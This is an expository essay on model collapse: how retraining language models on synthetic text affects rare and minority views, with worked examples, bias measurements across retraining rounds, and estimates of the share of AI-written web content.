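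The models in the experiment generated text by beam search, which follows several likely continuations and keeps the most probable one. This favours common wording at every round, much as conformity does in people, so the experiment did not isolate drift. Over the generations, the output shifted toward text to which the first model assigned high probability. It also included more and more passages that the first model would never have produced, so the models were adding their own errors as well as losing rare content.

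Shumailov and colleagues argue that the loss of improbable events matters for fairness because such events are often relevant to marginalised groups. This is plausible but goes beyond their experiments, which did not measure opinions.

### Keeping the original text

In the main version of that experiment, each new dataset replaced the last. Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that old web pages stay online when new ones appear. They found that if model output accumulates alongside the original data, the models' error no longer grows without limit.

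A simple case shows why. Suppose 60% of human texts favour a policy. A developer collects 100 of them, and each new model adds 100 texts to the pool and trains the next model on everything in it. The first sample will typically be off by about 5 percentage points. The first batch of model output makes up half the pool, the second a third and the third a quarter, so each batch's random error moves the pool less than the last. The variance of the pool's share can never exceed

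(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ...) = 0.0024 × π²/6.

If each batch is added to the earlier ones, the typical error stays within about 6.3 percentage points, however many rounds follow. If each batch replaced the last, the typical error would reach 39 points by the hundredth sample, and one of the views would eventually disappear.

Growing datasets also limit drift. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, proved for two simple statistical models that collapse occurs unless the data grow fast enough or remain in use. In the policy example, doubling the sample every round would keep the typical error below 7 points even with complete replacement. Real training sets have grown quickly. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

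Accumulation, which means adding model output to human text instead of replacing it, does not make model output as good as human text. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work by Kazdan and colleagues in which the final model still performed worse than one trained only on real data.

Accumulation slows the effect of a consistent bias but doesn't stop it. If each model expresses a view 20% less often than its training text does, and adds as many texts to the pool as there were human texts at the start, the view keeps 66% of its original share after ten rounds, compared with 11% when each model's output replaces the earlier texts. After a hundred rounds it keeps 43%, and the decline continues. The human texts all remain in the pool, but they make up less and less of it.

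### Eight meanings of collapse

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers define "model collapse" differently. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions. Three define it as any increase, a catastrophic increase or an unlimited increase in a model's average error on real data. Four others concern the loss of variety, the disappearance of rare data, the blurring of distinct groups and the appearance of invented content. The eighth is a change in how much a model gains from additional data.

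The same result can count as collapse under one definition and not under another. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

Average error is the wrong measure of how well a model preserves minority views. If a view should have a probability of 0.1% and the model gives it only a tenth of that, the model's average loss rises by just 0.0014, compared with 0.31 for a model that turns a 60/40 split into 90/10. Average error can therefore stay within a guaranteed bound while many small views almost disappear.

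Schaeffer and colleagues expect that models trained on a mixture of old and new data will avoid catastrophic failure, but that some rare content will disappear. They do not know how much or how fast. Schaeffer, who also worked on the accumulation study, expects this loss despite thinking that others have exaggerated the general danger.

### When people or filters choose the text

People publish only the model answers they like, and developers then filter what they collect. Suppose users are half as likely to publish an answer that expresses a certain view as one that doesn't, and no new human text is added. The odds that an answer expresses that view then halve with each round of retraining, so a view that starts in 10% of answers falls to about 0.35% after five rounds.

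Ferbach and colleagues studied this kind of curation mathematically in 2024. According to *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026), they showed that choosing outputs by human preference makes the variance of those outputs vanish. Such selection can remove minority views without any dislike of minorities, because a slight, steady preference for something else is enough.

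Qiao and colleagues proved a similar result for filters meant to protect quality. Their example is a hospital that compares synthetic patient records with those of its own patients. The filter prefers similar records and rejects accurate records of people the hospital rarely treats. A developer who judged political writing by its resemblance to a few newspapers would make the same mistake.

In their model, the data follow a bell curve. Each round generates new data, keeps the fraction closest to a target and adds it to everything collected so far. They proved that the average moves to the target and the variance falls to zero, even though nobody deletes the original data. The variance shrinks at least as fast as a power of the number of rounds, t:

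variance = O(t^−ψ),

where ψ is a positive number that depends on how much variety the filter removes.

Suppose opinions lie on a scale, the target is the average opinion, and the filter keeps the half of new texts closest to that target. The kept texts have about a seventh of the variance of the unfiltered texts, so ψ is about 0.86. If each round adds as many texts as the original collection had, the variance of the whole collection falls to 14% of its starting value after ten rounds and to 2% after a hundred.

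The proof assumes that synthetic data eventually swamps the original data. If a tenth of every new batch were fresh, unfiltered human text, the variance could never fall to zero. Qiao and colleagues also show that a filter with access to the full distribution would solve the problem in principle. No single hospital has that access, so they propose that several institutions build a shared reference without exchanging records. This reduced the loss of diversity in their tests.

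A count of how often a minority appears can miss the loss of its most typical members. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained image generators for six rounds on small mixtures of real and synthetic pictures of clothing, with random noise added to the synthetic ones. At the end, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their proper share. The noise had pushed other items into the "bag" category and scattered the real bags. Nobody has shown the same effect for opinions, but successive models could keep mentioning pacifism at the usual rate while losing the arguments that pacifists actually make.

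### Gender and occupation over five rounds

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether retraining strengthens a stereotype. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, on 27,752 human-written biographies, with the same number for each of 28 professions. They then had the model write synthetic biographies for further training.

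The model wrote the synthetic biographies in two ways. In seeded generation, it continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, so almost half of the text was still human. In few-shot generation, it saw three real biographies and wrote a new one. The researchers also compared continuing each round of training from the previous round's weights with restarting each round from the same earlier version of the model, so that only the synthetic text changed.

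To measure bias, they showed the model real biographies and asked it to choose between the correct profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician. For each profession c, they subtracted its accuracy on women from its accuracy on men. The overall gender gap combines the 28 differences:

gap = √[(1/28) Σ (accuracy for men in c − accuracy for women in c)²].

The table shows this gap in percentage points. The last row shows scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Random guessing scores 25%, and the model started at 42.1%.

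| Extra rounds | Human text only | Seeded, continued | Few-shot, continued | Seeded, restarted | Few-shot, restarted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 5 | – | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |
| MMLU after 4 rounds | 34.6% | 33.8% | 26.9% | 39.3% | 39.4% |

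The smallest gap after training on synthetic text is larger than the largest gap after training on human text alone. This is good evidence that the synthetic text, rather than just more training on biographies, widened the gap.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias rises before quality falls, which would make it an early warning of collapse. With seeded generation and continued training, the first round fits this conclusion, since the gap rose by 2.7 points while the MMLU score hardly moved. But the gap then stayed level for two rounds while MMLU fell by more than six points, and only afterwards jumped to 20.4.

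With few-shot generation and continued training, the gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round and then shrank almost to its starting value. The model had not become fairer in any useful sense, since by the fifth round its MMLU score was 24.6%, no better than guessing, and its accuracy on the biographies had dropped from 80% to 72%. Its gap for attorneys fell from 44 points to almost nothing, probably because the model had begun to give the same answer for nearly all of them. The gap would be hard to use as an early warning because it can shrink as the damage gets worse.

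Proskurina and colleagues stress that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, improved from 16.1 to 10.6 in the seeded runs while bias grew. But they measured it on each round's own training data, so the improvement shows that the model fitted its synthetic text more closely, not that it predicted human writing better. The fall in MMLU is ambiguous because, after four extra rounds, the model trained only on human biographies had lost nearly as much as the one trained on seeded text. Most of that loss therefore came from the narrow subject matter.

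### Drift or a stronger stereotype

Some individual changes appear to follow stereotypes. At the start, when the choice was between "attorney" and "paralegal", the model recognised male attorneys 21 points more often than female ones. After five rounds of seeded generation with continued training, that gap had grown to 49 points. When the choice was between "nurse" and "physician", the model recognised female nurses more often than male ones, and the gap grew from 9 points to 43.

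These two professions account for about two-thirds of the increase in the sum of squared gaps. Across all 28 professions, the gap widened in 20, narrowed in seven and stayed at zero in one. Proskurina and colleagues say that training reinforced existing associations instead of adding arbitrary noise. Yet among the eight professions with the largest initial gaps, the gap widened in four and narrowed in four.

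Noise alone could also raise the overall score. The formula squares each difference, so random movement in either direction tends to increase the total. The score for the restarted seeded runs went from 17.4 to 14.2 to 18.3 in successive rounds, which suggests that chance moves it by several points. The paper reports no repeated runs. If the gap for nurses widened in all of ten repetitions, that would point to a directional bias, whereas a mix of widening and narrowing would point to drift.

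Other measures moved in different directions. The model gave the stereotyped version a higher probability in 57.8% of sentence pairs at first, 61.3% after one seeded round, and 55.6% by the fifth. Its score doubled on SoFa, which measures how unevenly a model assigns probability to stereotypes about different groups.

These tests don't measure opinions, but one of the sample biographies contains one. The human original describes a dietitian who "does not believe in diets". Given the same opening words, the model's third version wrote about preventing obesity, and its fourth and fifth wrote about weight loss or weight management. The opening didn't hint at the unusual view, so no single continuation could be expected to include it. But if nearly all continuations express the conventional view, the unusual one will be missing from the next training set.

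### How much of the web is machine-written

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled English-language pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. By the end of that period, detection software classified about 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

The machine-written pages were more similar in meaning to one another than the human-written ones were, with an average similarity of 0.070 against 0.053. They also scored much higher for positive sentiment, at 0.70 against 0.34. This fits the retelling experiments, in which models wrote more positively when they could invent material. But people may use AI mainly for certain kinds of page, such as advertising, that would be positive and repetitive whoever wrote them. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant evidence that writing style had become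 more uniform across the web or that factual errors had become more common.

Developers train models on old web pages as well as new ones. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, the public archive from which many training sets come. After correcting for detection errors, it estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. That share was growing by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 in 2023 and 2024.

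| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| Addresses ending in .com | 29.5% |
| Addresses ending in .edu | 6.1% |
| Addresses ending in .gov | 5.8% |
| Sites most central to the web's network of links | 11.6% |
| Sites least central | 27.5% |

A developer who favours well-known sources will therefore collect less machine-written text than the average suggests. The pattern may still hurt small groups, because AI text is filling the least central sites fastest, and these include the pages of individuals and local organisations, where unusual views are likely to be found.

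### How closely real training resembles the loops

Current web data are a long way from a closed loop, because most of the text is still human. Suppose a fraction m of every new training set is human text that expresses a view at its original rate, and the rest comes from a model that expresses it less often than its own training text does, by a fraction d. After many rounds, the view settles at

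m / [1 − (1 − m)(1 − d)]

of its original share.

| Human share of the text | Models express the view 20% less | 50% less | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 94% | 86% | 76% |
| 50% | 83% | 67% | 50% |
| 25% | 63% | 40% | 25% |

With today's average mix of human and AI pages, a moderate bias makes a minority view lose only 6% of its share. This estimate is rough because many AI pages are human texts that a model edited, and people who read machine-written pages may stop expressing the view. Developers can also use crawls from before 2022, which the larger companies already have.

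The web contains text from many different models, which may also help. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) examines networks of models that learn from one another. A model in such a network can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing, as long as that data comes from models with stable sources of their own. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues that differences between models reduce the loss of knowledge. The protection depends on how different the models are, and Jiang and colleagues found that many answer open-ended requests similarly.

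Post-training is much closer to the laboratory loops. Much of the new data developers generate for it is model output, the datasets are far smaller than a web crawl, and developers select the data for quality. All three conditions put rare views at risk. OLMo 3's Think models lost most of their diversity in one round of fine-tuning on such data. This risk is separate from the effects of a changing web, which Dolezal and colleagues expect post-training to escape because developers mostly generate new data for it instead of collecting pages.
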